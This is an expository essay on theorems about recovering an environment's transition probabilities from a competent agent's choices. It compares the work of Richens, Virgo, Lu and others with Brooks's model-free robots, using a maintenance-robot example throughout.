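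Richens and colleagues note that the outsider can also skip most of the questions by using a binary search, which tries the middle value of r, then the middle of whichever half must contain the switch, and so on. This finds a switch among 49 values in about six questions, so 12,000 questions would cover the whole world. The method works even if the robot switches its bet more than once as r rises, because the proof requires only some r* at which the robot bets on "at most" after betting on "more than" at r* − 1, and a binary search always ends at such a point or at one end of the range.

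The outsider also never has to watch the robot do anything, because each question concerns its first move from its starting position. The robot can stand in one corner of the workshop while the outsider works out how often replacing a fuse succeeds at the other end of the building.

There are few goals, but each is very long when written out in full. "At most r answers" stands for a list of every qualifying pattern of answers, joined by "or". For ten calls and r = 3, the left-hand bet covers 176 patterns and the right-hand bet 848. For 49 calls, the two bets together cover more than 500 trillion. Cifuentes points out that these goals grow exponentially with depth and shows that goals with only two sequences can replace them.

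Richens and colleagues also give a simpler method of this kind, with weaker guarantees. The outsider first asks whether the robot would rather bet on one answered call or one unanswered call, which shows whether P is above or below one half. In the office's case it is below. The outsider then offers a choice between ten unanswered calls in a row and k answered calls in a row, and raises k. The chance of ten unanswered calls is 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028, while the chance of two answered calls is 0.09 and of three is 0.027, so an optimal robot switches to the unanswered calls at k = 3. Subtracting one half from k, as before, and solving P^2.5 = (1 − P)^10 gives an estimate of about 0.28.

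Because the theorem uses only a small number of goals, it applies even to agents that are not general. If an agent is competent on these bets alone, its choices determine the whole transition function, which someone could in principle use to plan for any other goal. Richens and colleagues take this as a hint that training on some sets of simple tasks might be enough to produce wide abilities.

A critic could object that the assumption nearly contains the conclusion, because doing well on the bets is close to knowing how often each action succeeds. The formal reply is that the bets are built from the same parts as ordinary instructions, so an agent that can carry out every instruction of a given length can also carry out the bets. This reply is weaker for real agents. Most things people ask of a robot do not depend on whether an event happens 14 or 15 times in 49, and a robot could serve its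 owners well for years without facing such a question.

### Planning, inverse reinforcement learning and the missing third problem

Richens and colleagues compare the theorem with two older problems. In all three cases, the task is to work out an environment, a goal or a policy from the other two.

| Problem | Starts with | Works out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Environment and goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Environment and policy | Goal |
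| Extraction | Policy and goal | Environment |

The maintenance robot's first choice can illustrate all three. Someone who knows that the repair succeeds with probability 0.72 and the engineer route with probability 0.6 can plan, and will choose to open the panel. Someone who knows these odds and sees the robot leave for the engineer can try to infer its goal. The robot might value the engineer's company, or have a different task from the one its owner had in mind. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which seeks the reward that explains an agent's behaviour. Someone who knows that the robot is pursuing the stated goal competently, and sees it leave for the engineer, learns that the engineer route can't be much worse than the repair.

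According to Richens and colleagues, an inverse reinforcement learner can fully determine a reward function only by seeing the best policy in several environments. Similarly, an extractor can determine the environment only by seeing the policy for several goals. In both cases, a single choice is compatible with many explanations, and seeing choices across more environments or goals gradually rules them out.

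The table also shows why the paper calls learning a sufficiently capable policy "informationally equivalent" to learning an accurate world model. Planning turns a model into a policy for any goal, and extraction turns the policy back into a model. The equivalence is approximate, because the extracted model is accurate only to within the error bound. It also ignores computation. Planning over long horizons can require a great deal of it even with a perfect model, so two systems with the same information may differ greatly in what they can do with it.

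The division into three works only if two of the items are known. Extraction assumes that the goal is known. If the robot had a hidden preference for left turns, it would bet on "at most r" too early, and the outsider would conclude that the office seldom answers. An observer who knew neither the robot's goal nor its environment could attribute the same behaviour to the preference or to the office.

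### Competence in place of rationality

Economists and philosophers have long had theorems that derive beliefs from behaviour. The best known is by the statistician Leonard Savage. Roughly, if an agent's preferences among actions satisfy certain axioms of rationality, the agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility relative to a particular set of probabilities. Savage's theorem therefore also derives something like a world model from choices, which raises the question of what the newer theorem adds.

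Savage's theorem assumes that the agent has a complete ranking of the available actions that obeys his axioms. Richens and colleagues use only the action the agent takes, and replace the axioms with a standard of performance. They argue that this is the safer assumption because current AI systems break the axioms and an experimenter can measure competence.

The conclusions differ more. Savage's probabilities are the agent's own and need not be accurate. Richens and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks its actions at random. A utility function and a set of beliefs may fit its behaviour perfectly, though the agent needs no knowledge of its environment to behave this way. Their own theorem recovers the real transition probabilities, within the margin, because the agent's success is measured in the real environment. They also observe that theorems like Savage's usually deal with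 one-step choices, for which an agent needs no model.

A small change to the assumptions combines the two approaches. The agent must do nearly as well as possible according to its own model instead of in the real world. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof then works unchanged and that the same procedure recovers the agent's subjective model. This version presupposes that the agent has a model, so it can't show that agents need one. But it requires less of the agent than Savage does, since the agent may plan imperfectly and need not rank the actions it rejects.

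Suppose the robot believes that the office answers half its calls, when the true rate is 0.3. It turns right for every r up to 4 and switches at 5, so the procedure returns 0.5. This matches the robot's belief but not the office's behavior. The case doesn't contradict the theorem, because the robot is not competent. At r = 4 it bets on more than 4 answers, which has a probability of 0.150, when betting on 4 or fewer would have succeeded with probability 0.850. Its failure rate on that goal is at least 0.82.

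An outsider who had only the robot's choices could not detect the mistake, because the procedure returns a number in either case. To treat that number as a fact about the office, the outsider needs independent evidence that the robot succeeds about as often as possible. But the best possible success rate depends on the transition probabilities, which the outsider is trying to discover. A long record of good results or a comparison with other agents would help, but neither comes from the robot's choices.

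## The view that competence needs no model, or that the model is the observer's

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Rodney Brooks's view that competence needs no model. They concede that the success of model-free agents across a wide range of tasks and environments has largely supported him. Brooks and others also built or simulated agents that did their jobs with no apparent model, and anyone who claims that competence requires a model has to account for them. One reply is that each of these agents could do very little. Another, from Virgo and colleagues, is that an observer can interpret even the simplest of them as having a model, though sometimes an empty one.

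### Robots that consult the world

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) made the engineering case against models. Early mobile robots, such as Shakey at SRI and the Cart at Stanford, sensed their surroundings, built a two- or three-dimensional model of them, and gave the model to a planner, which used only the model until it had a plan. Even with the largest computers available and simplified, mostly static rooms, these robots were extremely slow, and most of the computing went into perception and model-building. The Cart failed when the sun moved and the shifting shadows disrupted its estimate of its position.

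Brooks's robots repeatedly checked their sensors instead. An internal model takes effort to maintain and is never complete, whereas a robot can look at the world again at any time. Brooks summed this up in the slogan "The world is its own best model." His first robot of this kind, Allen, used sonar to avoid people and furniture. He reports that it did better than the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computation, although the two robots had different sensors.

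A later robot, Herbert, wandered about looking for soda cans, picked one up and brought it back to where it had started. Its builders designed it to store nothing for longer than three seconds and to pass no messages between its modules. A laser scanner found a can, and the robot turned until its arm was in front of it. The arm's controller received no signal that a can was there. It monitored the wheels and moved the arm when they stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. To get home, Herbert followed rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left", using one set when its fingers were apart and another when they held a can. The position of the fingers therefore served as the robot's record of whether it had found anything. If a person put a can in its hand, the arm retracted as if Herbert had found the can itself.

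The robot Herbert picked up cans more than a hundred times and drove around reliably for many hours, though Brooks describes only one demonstration of the whole task. Herbert did not plan paths or build maps, though it appeared to do both. Its designers knew the building and chose turning rules that would make Herbert retrace its path. Those rules contain a few facts about doors, and this task required no others.

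### Vehicles and an evolved agent

The cyberneticist Valentino Braitenberg made a similar point with thought experiments in his book *Vehicles*. One of his simplest machines has two light sensors and two motorized wheels. Each sensor speeds up the wheel on the opposite side, so a lamp to the left makes the right wheel turn faster, and the vehicle swings towards the lamp and accelerates into it. Someone who did not know the wiring might call this aggression. If each sensor instead drives the wheel on its own side, the vehicle turns away from the lamp and seems timid. Shalizi's review of the book notes that all of Braitenberg's machines could be built, and that people built some very similar ones in the 1940s and 1950s.

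Braitenberg drew from this a "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". *Braitenberg Vehicles*, an introduction to a simulator of these machines, explains that guessing a mechanism from behaviour is much harder than designing a mechanism that produces the behaviour. This is a good reason to distrust the impression that an agent must be consulting a model. Extraction is less exposed to this problem because it recovers the environment's probabilities without identifying the agent's mechanism.

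In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Beer (2003) studied a task that seems to need an internal description of objects. His simulated agent slides left and right while objects fall towards it one at a time, and it has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It has seven distance sensors and a network of fourteen artificial neurons, seven for the sensors, two for the motors and five in between. A genetic algorithm set the connection strengths by varying them over many generations and keeping the variants that performed best.

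The best agent scored an average of 97% over 10,000 random trials, on a measure that rewards ending near circles and far from diamonds. It first centres the object in its view, then scans back and forth beneath it. The scans shrink until the agent is centred under a circle, but if the object is a diamond, the agent makes a large movement away. A diamond that starts exactly overhead always lands on the agent, because its body and network are symmetrical and nothing pushes it to one side. Beer argues that an internal state matters mainly for how it affects the agent's response to later input, and he doubts that assigning the state a meaning adds much. Andy Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, praised the analysis and said that such behaviour looks, at least on the surface, like a good candidate for a more traditional explanation.

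In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, Fitzpatrick evolved agents with the same body and network. All distinguished the shapes by width. The circles were 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42, measured from corner to corner. When he gave an agent a circle widened to match a diamond, it fled, and when he gave it a diamond shrunk to match a circle, it caught it. The activity of every intermediate neuron correlated with the object's width, so an observer looking for a "representation" of shape could have found one almost anywhere. Fitzpatrick argues that nothing is a representation unless someone or something uses it as one.

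Some agents of this general type work without memory. *Reactive Agents and Perceptual Ambiguity* compared agents with and without internal memory on a similar sorting task, in which the same sensor reading can call for different responses, and both kinds managed the task. An agent without memory must respond to the same reading in the same way, so it can succeed only by moving in ways that change what it senses next.

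### One task or many

Few of these agents come near the range of goals that the theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes.

| Agent | What it can do | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Braitenberg's simplest vehicles | Approach or avoid a light, depending on the wiring | Nothing |
| Beer's agent | Catch circles and avoid diamonds | Short-lived activity in its neurons |
| Herbert | Collect soda cans | Nothing for longer than three seconds |
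| Toto | Go to any landmark it has recorded | A map of landmarks |

Neither Beer's agent nor Herbert could be given a new goal, such as catching diamonds or fetching a cup. Herbert's circumstances varied, with cluttered desks and people walking past, but its goal stayed the same. These agents are therefore not counterexamples to the theorem, and show only that a single task can require very little knowledge.

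Toto, which Maja Mataric built in Brooks's laboratory, is the exception. It wandered around offices and recorded landmarks such as walls and corridors, linking each to its neighbours. When Toto had to reach a landmark, a signal spread from that landmark through the links, adding up the distances. When the signal reached the landmark where Toto was, it gave a recommended direction. In the terms used here, Toto had a rough, partial world model of which landmark it would reach by setting off in a given direction. It also compared its landmark readings with predictions.

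Brooks did not regard Toto as a retreat. He objected to complete, centralised and symbolic models but accepted partial ones, and complained that critics had wrongly accused him of rejecting all representation. He wrote that navigation more general than Herbert's may sometimes require a map. Toto has a map because its designer gave it one, so the robot does not prove that pursuing many goals requires one. But the most flexible robot in the table is also the only one with a map, which weakens the case of anyone who cites Brooks's robots as evidence that broad competence needs no model.

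His slogan also leaves out the fact that an agent can observe how things stand now, but not what would happen if it took an action. Watching the radio does not reveal how often the engineer's office answers, and the maintenance robot has to bet before it makes any calls.

Brooks could reasonably answer from *Intelligence Without Reason*, which describes most daily activity as routine behaviour in a fairly benign world, where an agent can usually look again and retry. If Herbert misses a can, it can find another one, so it hardly needs to know its odds of success. The proof by Richens and colleagues relies on goals that allow no second attempt, and the two sides disagree partly over how many such goals an agent must handle to count as intelligent.

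### Beliefs read off from success

Virgo and colleagues begin with much weaker assumptions. They describe the agent and its environment as two machines that run in step, with no randomness.

The agent has an internal state x, which determines its action r(x). After a sensor reading o, its next state is u(x, o). The environment has a state y. When the agent takes action a, the rule (y′, o) = e(y, a) gives the environment's new state y′ and the agent's sensor reading o, which may reveal very little about y. Computer scientists call the agent a Moore machine and the environment a Mealy machine. The coupled machines form a single system with state (x, y).

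An observer specifies a good set, G, of the pairs of environment and agent states that count as success. G can restrict the environment, such as a room's temperature, or the agent itself, such as an animal's body temperature. The agent is a good regulator if G has a nonempty subset, the regulating set R, that the coupled system never leaves once inside. If the system starts in R, the agent therefore always succeeds.

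Virgo and colleagues use the example of a thermostat that should keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. The details that follow are invented. The temperature is always a whole number, and each minute it rises by one degree if the heater is on and falls by one degree if it is off. The sensor reports only "cold" (20 or below), "fine" (21 to 23) or "hot" (24 or above). The thermostat turns the heater on when the reading is "cold", turns it off when the reading is "hot", and otherwise leaves it as it is.

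The largest regulating set contains every pair in which the thermostat is heating and the room is between 19 and 24, or the thermostat is off and the room is between 20 and 25. The remaining pairs in the good set leave it at the next step. For example, if the heater is on at 25, the room reaches 26.

To attribute beliefs to the thermostat, the observer assigns to each of its states x the set

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R},

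the temperatures that can accompany that state inside the regulating set. When the thermostat is heating, the observer interprets it as believing that the room is between 19 and 24. When it is off, the attributed belief is 20 to 25.

These beliefs must also change as a reasoner's would. Someone who knew that the room was between 19 and 24 degrees and that the heater was on would expect it to be between 20 and 25 a minute later, and a reading would narrow that range. The table gives the result in each case and the thermostat's next state.

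| State and attributed belief | A minute later | After "cold" | After "fine" | After "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating, 19–24 | 20–25 | 20, heating | 21–23, heating | 24–25, off |
| Off, 20–25 | 19–24 | 19–20, heating | 21–23, off | 24, off |

Virgo and colleagues call the attribution consistent if every result lies within the belief that goes with the new state. That holds here; for instance, 24–25 lies within the 20–25 that goes with "off". The new belief may be vaguer than the evidence warrants, as it is here, because they allow the imagined reasoner to forget details, and a thermostat with two states has to forget nearly everything.

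Their main result, Theorem 3.4, is that an agent is a good regulator with sets G and R if and only if the beliefs read off from R update consistently, at least one agent state has a nonempty belief, and in every state the attributed belief implies that the goal is being met. The thermostat meets the last condition because both beliefs lie within 19–25.

The proof is short because each condition on the beliefs restates a condition on R. Suppose the thermostat is heating and the room is at 23. A minute later the room is at 24, the sensor reads "hot" and the thermostat switches off. The system stays in R only if R contains the pair "off, 24". Consistency requires the belief for "off" to include 24, which is the same condition. Virgo and colleagues describe the belief map and its counterpart for goals as R and G in disguise.

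### Trivial models and real patterns

Because the theorem covers every good regulator, it also covers objects that nobody would call agents. Virgo and colleagues discuss a doorstop, which has one state and which a person wants to hold a door open. The observer can attribute to it the belief that the system is somewhere in the regulating set, and this belief never needs to change because the system never leaves that set. The environment in this attributed model may be very complicated, but nothing about the doorstop varies with it.

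Virgo and colleagues place a detective who gathers clues and rules out suspects at the other extreme. The observer would attribute to the detective beliefs that change with each discovery and reflect real knowledge of the case. They place many artificial-life agents, including Braitenberg's and Beer's, between these two extremes, but do not yet offer a measure of how trivial a model is. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that engineers should always begin by building a model, since the model attributed to a successful regulator may be as trivial as the doorstop's.

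Virgo and colleagues hold that whether a system has a model depends partly on the stance an observer takes. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals. The observer decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which regulating set to use. The choice of regulating set affects which beliefs the observer attributes to the agent. The thermostat, for example, has a smaller regulating set in which the room is between 20 and 23 when the heater is on and between 21 and 24 when it is off. On this interpretation, the reading "cold" is impossible while the heater is on, but on the wider interpretation it is an ordinary event. The same device supports both interpretations, and Virgo and colleagues think it makes little sense to ask which is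 correct, unless the question is about something external such as the designer's intention.

The observer cannot attribute just any belief, however. Suppose someone interprets the heating thermostat as believing that the room is between 20 and 22. If the room is at 22, it will be at 23 a minute later, the sensor will report "fine", and the heater will stay on. The actual temperature would then be outside the range the thermostat supposedly believes, so the interpretation fails. Whether an interpretation works depends on how the device and the room behave, and Virgo and colleagues follow Dennett in calling such patterns of behavior real.

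### Is an extracted model only a reading?

Like Richens and colleagues, Virgo and colleagues infer models from success, whatever the agent's internal design, and regard Conant and Ashby's definition of a model as inadequate. They also suggest that their theory could provide groundwork for research on extracting models.

Virgo and colleagues take the environment's rule e as given, and the observer attributes that rule to the agent. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees with a heater that warms it by one degree a minute. The same thermostat still keeps the room in that range with a stronger heater that adds two degrees a minute, so the observer can attribute to it a model of a room that warms by two degrees. If the heater added three, the room would sooner or later reach 26. The thermostat's success therefore rules out some heaters, but it does not determine whether the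 heater adds one degree a minute or two.

Richens and colleagues need many goals to work out the environment's rule from the agent's choices. For example, a controller that sees the exact temperature might start at 20 with the goal of either heating now and being at 22 in two minutes, or staying off now and being at 21 in two minutes. Only the first option can succeed with the weaker heater, and only the second with the stronger one. A controller that reliably meets such goals has to act differently in the two rooms, so its first move reveals which heater it has.

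This gives Richens and colleagues a reply to the suggestion that any model is just the observer's interpretation. Once the agent, its possible actions and its goals are settled, a competent agent's choices determine each transition probability to within a stated error. Two people who follow the same procedure get the same numbers, and anyone with access to the environment can check them. The observer has no second regulating set to choose that would give a different model. It is hard to call such a model just an interpretation, and the doorstop has no comparable model.

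The reply still needs an observer to decide where the agent ends, what counts as a state and which goal the agent is pursuing. Virgo and colleagues suggest that one might eliminate the observer by studying all possible boundaries, goals and ways of achieving those goals. Richens and colleagues partly do this for goals by requiring competence on every goal up to some depth, but they leave the choice of boundary to the observer.

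Even an accurate model may not belong to the agent. A forester may be able to estimate past rainfall accurately from a tree's rings, but few people would say that the tree has a model of the weather. The case for the agent having a model is stronger, because its success depends on choices that carry the information, whereas the tree would grow just as well if nobody could read its rings. Determining whether the agent also stores the information in a form it uses to choose requires tests of its internals.

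## What an agent that pursues only immediate goals must know

The error bound that Richens and colleagues prove is useless for agents whose goals have depth 1. This leaves open whether such agents can manage without a world model or need one that the bound is too crude to detect. Their second theorem settles the question for what the paper calls myopic agents, which pursue only next-step goals. It shows that even a perfect myopic agent's choices do not narrow the possible values of any single transition probability.

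### What the theorem covers

A goal is myopic if the agent must meet it immediately after its first action. Examples are "at the next step, the machine is running" and "at the next step, be at the engineer's door or at the charging point". A myopic goal may also name the action to take on arrival, but the agent controls that, so only the state matters. Every myopic goal can therefore be described by a set of target states, y. If the agent takes action a in state s, its chance of success is P(y|s,a), the total probability of reaching a state in the set.

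The goal "eventually reach the engineer's door" also has depth 1, but the theorem excludes such goals. They would add little, because a persistent agent always achieves them eventually.

An optimal myopic agent takes an action with the highest possible chance of success on each myopic goal. Its failure rate on these goals is 0, and the theorem assumes nothing about its performance on longer ones. The result also holds for worse agents, because knowing only that an agent is fairly good rules out fewer worlds.

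The theorem then states that the best bound |P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)| ≤ ε that anyone can derive from this agent's policy is the trivial one, ε = 1. Taken literally, this is slightly wrong, because a guess of one half is never off by more than one half, though that guess uses no information about the agent. The proof shows that after the outsider has seen every choice the agent would make, each transition probability could still have any value from 0 to 1.

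### A world in which actions make no difference

The proof first shows that an optimal myopic agent needs only to look up its actions in a table that lists, for each state and each set of targets, one action with the highest chance of success. The table contains no probabilities.

The table needs a separate entry for each set of target states because the best actions for single states don't settle the rest. Suppose one action leads to state x half the time, a second leads to state y half the time, and both otherwise fail. A third action leads to x with probability 0.4 and to y with probability 0.4. It is the best choice only when the target is "x or y", which it reaches with probability 0.8. A world with 20 states has about a million sets of targets for each state, so the full table has about 21 million entries. If the world has 5 actions, its transition function has only 2,000 numbers, which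 are enough to compute the whole table. A myopic agent doesn't need a world model, but one might be a compact way to store what it does need.

Every possible table is compatible with a world in which all the actions available in a state have the same outcome probabilities. No action in such a world is better than any other, so every policy is optimal. The shared probability of reaching s' from s can be anything. Whatever a myopic agent chooses, the outsider therefore cannot rule out a world in which that probability is 0.01 for every action, or one in which it is 0.99.

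Here, the same set of choices is optimal whatever the value of P, so the agent can succeed without having learned that value. By contrast, no single set of choices was good enough in both of the workshops with different answering rates.

A critic might find this construction too convenient, because nobody would build an agent for a world where its actions make no difference. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, excludes such worlds at the outset by assuming that some actions have different effects. The conclusion survives that exclusion, however. Take any world and suppose that on 99 steps out of 100 chance alone decides what happens, whatever the agent does. On the remaining steps the world works as before. The chance of reaching a target set after action a becomes

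0.99 × Q(y|s) + 0.01 × P(y|s,a),

where Q gives the probabilities when chance decides. The first term is the same for all actions, so the best action for every target is also the same as before. Every state also remains reachable, as the theorem's assumptions require. By varying Q and making the share of steps left to chance large enough, one can give any chosen transition probability any value strictly between 0 and 1. This holds even if the outsider knows that the agent was never indifferent between two actions.

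### What the choices still reveal

Suppose the maintenance robot has opened the panel and can either replace the fuse or reset the breaker. The fuse gets the machine running with probability 0.8, as before, and the breaker with probability 0.5. Otherwise the machine stays dead. The table compares this world with four others. In the second and third, the robot's choice has no effect on 99 steps in 100. On those steps, the machine always stays dead in one world and always runs in the other.

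| World | Fuse gets it running | Breaker gets it running | Best for "running" | Best for "dead" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | Fuse | Breaker |
| Chance favours "dead" | 0.008 | 0.005 | Fuse | Breaker |
| Chance favours "running" | 0.998 | 0.995 | Fuse | Breaker |
| Actions identical | 0.3 | 0.3 | Either | Either |
| Breaker better | 0.5 | 0.8 | Breaker | Fuse |

A robot that chooses the fuse for "running" and the breaker for "dead" is optimal in the first four worlds. Its choices don't show whether a repair nearly always works or fails 99 times in 100.

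The robot's choices do rule out the fifth world. If the robot is optimal and picks the fuse, the fuse must be at least as likely to work as the breaker. This excludes half of all possible pairs of probabilities for the two actions, although either probability alone could still be anything. Richens and colleagues write that no procedure can "even partially determine" the transition probabilities from a myopic agent's policy. That is true of each probability separately but not of the probabilities together, because the agent's choices limit which combinations are possible.

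The robot's choices therefore reveal a ranking of its actions, though the ranking may be incomplete. The action an agent picks to reach a target is the one most likely to reach it, and the action it picks to avoid the target is the one least likely to reach it. If the agent has five actions, these two choices don't determine the order of the other three.

A ranking is useful, but it isn't enough for the robot to plan. In the original world, the robot should open the panel because the repair is more likely to succeed than fetching the engineer. If the fuse works with probability 0.008, the repair almost never succeeds, and the robot should leave for the engineer. The rankings are the same in both worlds but the right decisions differ, so the robot can't work out what to do from the rankings alone.

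### Whether the short horizon is responsible

Richens and colleagues conclude that world models are necessary only for agents that pursue goals with several sub-goals over several steps. But myopic goals are shorter than the goals in the main proof and also offer the agent a narrower range of comparisons. A myopic robot can compare the fuse with the breaker as ways of getting the machine running, but it never has to compare either of them with a probability that the outsider already knows.

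Such a comparison is possible even when the robot looks only one step ahead. Suppose the robot is at the radio, where the office answers a call with probability P, and an urn beside it holds balls of which a known fraction λ are red. The robot's goal is to have either an answered call or a red ball at the next step. An optimal robot calls if P is greater than λ and draws a ball if P is less than λ. If the outsider varies λ in steps of one hundredth and repeats the question, the value of λ at which the robot switches gives P to within a hundredth.

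The goal here is myopic in the sense of Theorem 2, but the outsider knows the odds of one action in advance. The theorem assumes no such knowledge. Its proof depends on the possibility that calling and drawing have identical outcomes, which the outsider's knowledge rules out.

The same point explains why Savage's theorem does not conflict with this one, although he derives a unique set of probabilities from one-step choices. His agent must rank every way of attaching prizes to events, and his axioms ensure that it can divide the possibilities into events as small as it likes, which serve the same purpose as the urn.

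A long horizon does not guarantee an informative comparison either. Suppose the outsider knows neither probability and offers the robot a choice between ten answered calls in a row and ten successful knocks in a row. The goal has a depth of 21, the same as the wager on ten radio calls. But P¹⁰ exceeds K¹⁰, where K is the chance that a knock succeeds, exactly when P exceeds K, so the robot's choice shows only which is more reliable. Similarly, in the row of five positions described by Cifuentes, the goal of returning from an end to the centre has a depth of two but reveals only which move is more reliable.

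Nayebi proves a more general result about even-odds bets on whether some event will follow a sequence of actions. The better side of every such bet can be the same in two worlds with different probabilities, however long the sequence. Bets against lotteries of known odds do recover the probabilities, even for one-step predictions.

### How repeated trials replace the urn

The main theorem works without an urn because its goals make the robot compare different numbers of successes in the same kind of trial. The outsider doesn't know P, but knows that the chance of two answers in a row is P² and the chance of one unanswered call is 1 − P. These are equal when P is about 0.618, so if the robot prefers the two answers, the outsider can infer that P is at least that high.

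We cannot ask this question with a myopic goal, because "answered" and "unanswered" are two outcomes of the same action. A robot that can only call or not call cannot show which outcome it expects. It needs an earlier move, such as turning left or right, to indicate its prediction, so the goal must take more than one step.

| What the robot compares | Depth | What an optimal choice reveals |
|---|---|---|
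| A call with a knock, for the same target | 1 | Which is more likely to succeed |
| A call with a draw from an urn of known λ | 1 | Whether P is above or below λ |
| One answered call with one unanswered call | 3 | Whether P is above or below 0.5 |
| Two answered calls with one unanswered call | 5 | Whether P is above or below about 0.618 |
| Ten answered calls with ten successful knocks | 21 | Which is more likely to succeed |
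| More than 3 answers in ten calls with at most 3 | 21 | Whether P is above or below about 0.355 |

Other counts give other dividing lines. Lu and colleagues, who study agents competent on only some long tasks, compare exactly r successes with exactly r + 1. For ten calls, the robot should prefer the larger number when P is above (r + 1)/11, so the ten possible comparisons have evenly spaced dividing lines from 1/11 to 10/11. With more calls, the lines are closer together. An agent that is competent on every goal up to some depth must handle all of these comparisons, which is why precision increases with depth in the main theorem.

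Depth has a second role when the agent is not optimal. Suppose P is 0.3 and the robot may lose up to a tenth of the best achievable chance of success. With the urn, it has to call when λ is below 0.27 and draw when λ is above 0.333. In between, it may do either, and mixing the balls in finer steps doesn't narrow this range. If the robot may lose nine tenths, it could call every time, even if all the balls were red, and the outsider would learn very little.

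Repeated trials narrow the gap because a small change in P greatly changes the chance of a long run of successes. If the goal is to get either ten answered calls in a row or a red ball in one draw from an urn with a similarly small share of red balls, losing a tenth of the chance of success corresponds to an error of only about 1% in P. The main theorem relies on the same effect when the agent performs poorly.

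A long horizon is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent's choices to reveal a probability. An optimal agent that looks only one step ahead reveals the probability if an outsider can offer it known odds for comparison, while an agent with long goals may reveal only a ranking. Without known odds, the outsider needs goals long enough to build a scale from the agent's own trials, and the agent must be competent on enough of those goals to locate the probability on that scale.

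## What an agent competent on only some tasks must know

The extraction proof requires an agent to do well on bets about every transition in its environment. Lu and colleagues doubt that any real agent is this competent, citing the "big world" hypothesis that an environment is too large for any agent to explore fully. They add that success often depends on a few steps. An agent shopping online has to log in, choose the right version of the item and submit the order, but it can be quite wrong about the rest of the site. They therefore ask what success on some goals implies about an agent's knowledge of particular transitions.

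### Small failures on long goals

The first result, Proposition 3.1, concerns a suboptimal agent that considers only the current state and its goal. For any failure rate δ below 1, this agent exceeds that rate at some goal depth.

The proof repeats one goal many times. Suppose the maintenance robot achieves 95% of the best possible chance on some goal, and its owner asks it to meet that goal fourteen times, returning to its starting point each time. If it loses 5% on every attempt, it achieves only 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49 of the best possible chance of meeting the goal all fourteen times, so it no longer satisfies δ = 0.5. With forty-five repetitions, it achieves less than a tenth.

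The proposition depends more on the restriction to agents without memory than on the repetition. A robot without memory always does the same thing at the radio while it pursues the same goal. It therefore cannot meet the goal "call from the radio now, and later switch the radio off", which an agent with a memory can always meet. The robot already fails at depth two, however well it knows its world. Richens and colleagues' agents may use their whole history, so the proposition does not cover them. An agent with a memory that performed perfectly except on one goal, where it lost 5%, would have a failure rate of 0.05 at every depth.

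The argument still fairly describes agents whose mistakes recur. Suppose a robot loses 1% of its best possible chance of success with each sub-goal, so that 1 − δ = 0.99ⁿ at depth n. For a transition probability of P = 0.5, the error bound from Richens and colleagues is then about 0.18 at depth 20, 0.12 at depth 100 and 0.26 at depth 400. Longer goals tighten the bound at first and then loosen it, and it never falls below about 0.12.

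### Goals that depend on one transition

Lu and colleagues respond by considering one transition at a time and looking for goals whose best achievable chance of success depends only on that transition's probability. The wager on ten radio calls is such a goal, but "Mend the machine" is not, because it depends on both the panel and the fuse. If an agent is reliable on the goals for one transition but unreliable on those for another, the guarantee covers only the first transition.

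Their bets are between exactly r answered calls and exactly r + 1. For m calls, the dividing lines, the values of P at which the two outcomes are equally likely, are 1/(m + 1) apart. If P is 0.3 and m is 10, an optimal robot switches at r = 3, and the estimate is the midpoint between the neighbouring lines 3/11 and 4/11, or about 0.32.

Theorem 3.2 covers a robot whose failure rate on these bets is at most δ, where δ is below 0.5. The error then satisfies

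|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

The first term reflects the spacing of the dividing lines. The second reflects the mistakes that δ permits, and it does not shrink as the number of trials grows.

The same n means different things in the two bounds, because Lu and colleagues use it for the number of trials and Richens and colleagues use it for goal depth. Twenty trials make a goal of depth 41, for which the new formula gives about 0.04 and the old one 0.11 when δ = 0.05 and P = 0.5. Putting n = 20 into the old formula would give about 0.17. The published comparisons put the same n into both formulas, which makes the old bound look about 1.4 times looser than it is. The table shows like-for-like figures for P = 0.5.

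| Trials | δ | Bound from Lu and colleagues | Bound from Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.051 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.123 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.092 | 0.056 |

The new bound is much tighter for an agent that is nearly optimal on goals of moderate length, but with δ = 0.2 the bound loses its advantage after about twenty trials. This happens because the chances of exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes stay close near the switching point, however many trials there are, so a robot whose chance of success may be up to a fifth below the best possible can always confuse them. By contrast, a bet between "at most r" and "more than r" successes becomes nearly certain one way or the other as the trials accumulate.

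The improvement at small δ also comes more from the proof than from the goals. With twenty calls, δ = 0.05 and a switch at 10, the new bets confine P to between 0.463 and 0.537, while the old bets confine it to a slightly narrower range, between about 0.472 and 0.528. The old bound does not reflect this because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality.

### Checking an agent against a known answer

Theorem 3.2 applies only to transitions on which the agent is competent, so using it requires identifying those transitions. Lu and colleagues give an algorithm for this, which they call certification. It offers the bets to the agent, computes the range of probabilities for which all the agent's choices would be acceptable at the given δ, and checks whether the true probability lies in that range. The algorithm therefore needs the true probability as an input.

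The robot believes the office answers half its calls, but the true rate is 0.3. With ten calls and δ = 0.1, it chooses to aim for exactly five answers rather than exactly four. That choice would be acceptable only if P were at least 0.43, so the algorithm rejects the transition. A robot that believed the rate was 0.3 would pass, since its choices are acceptable for any P between about 0.25 and 0.39.

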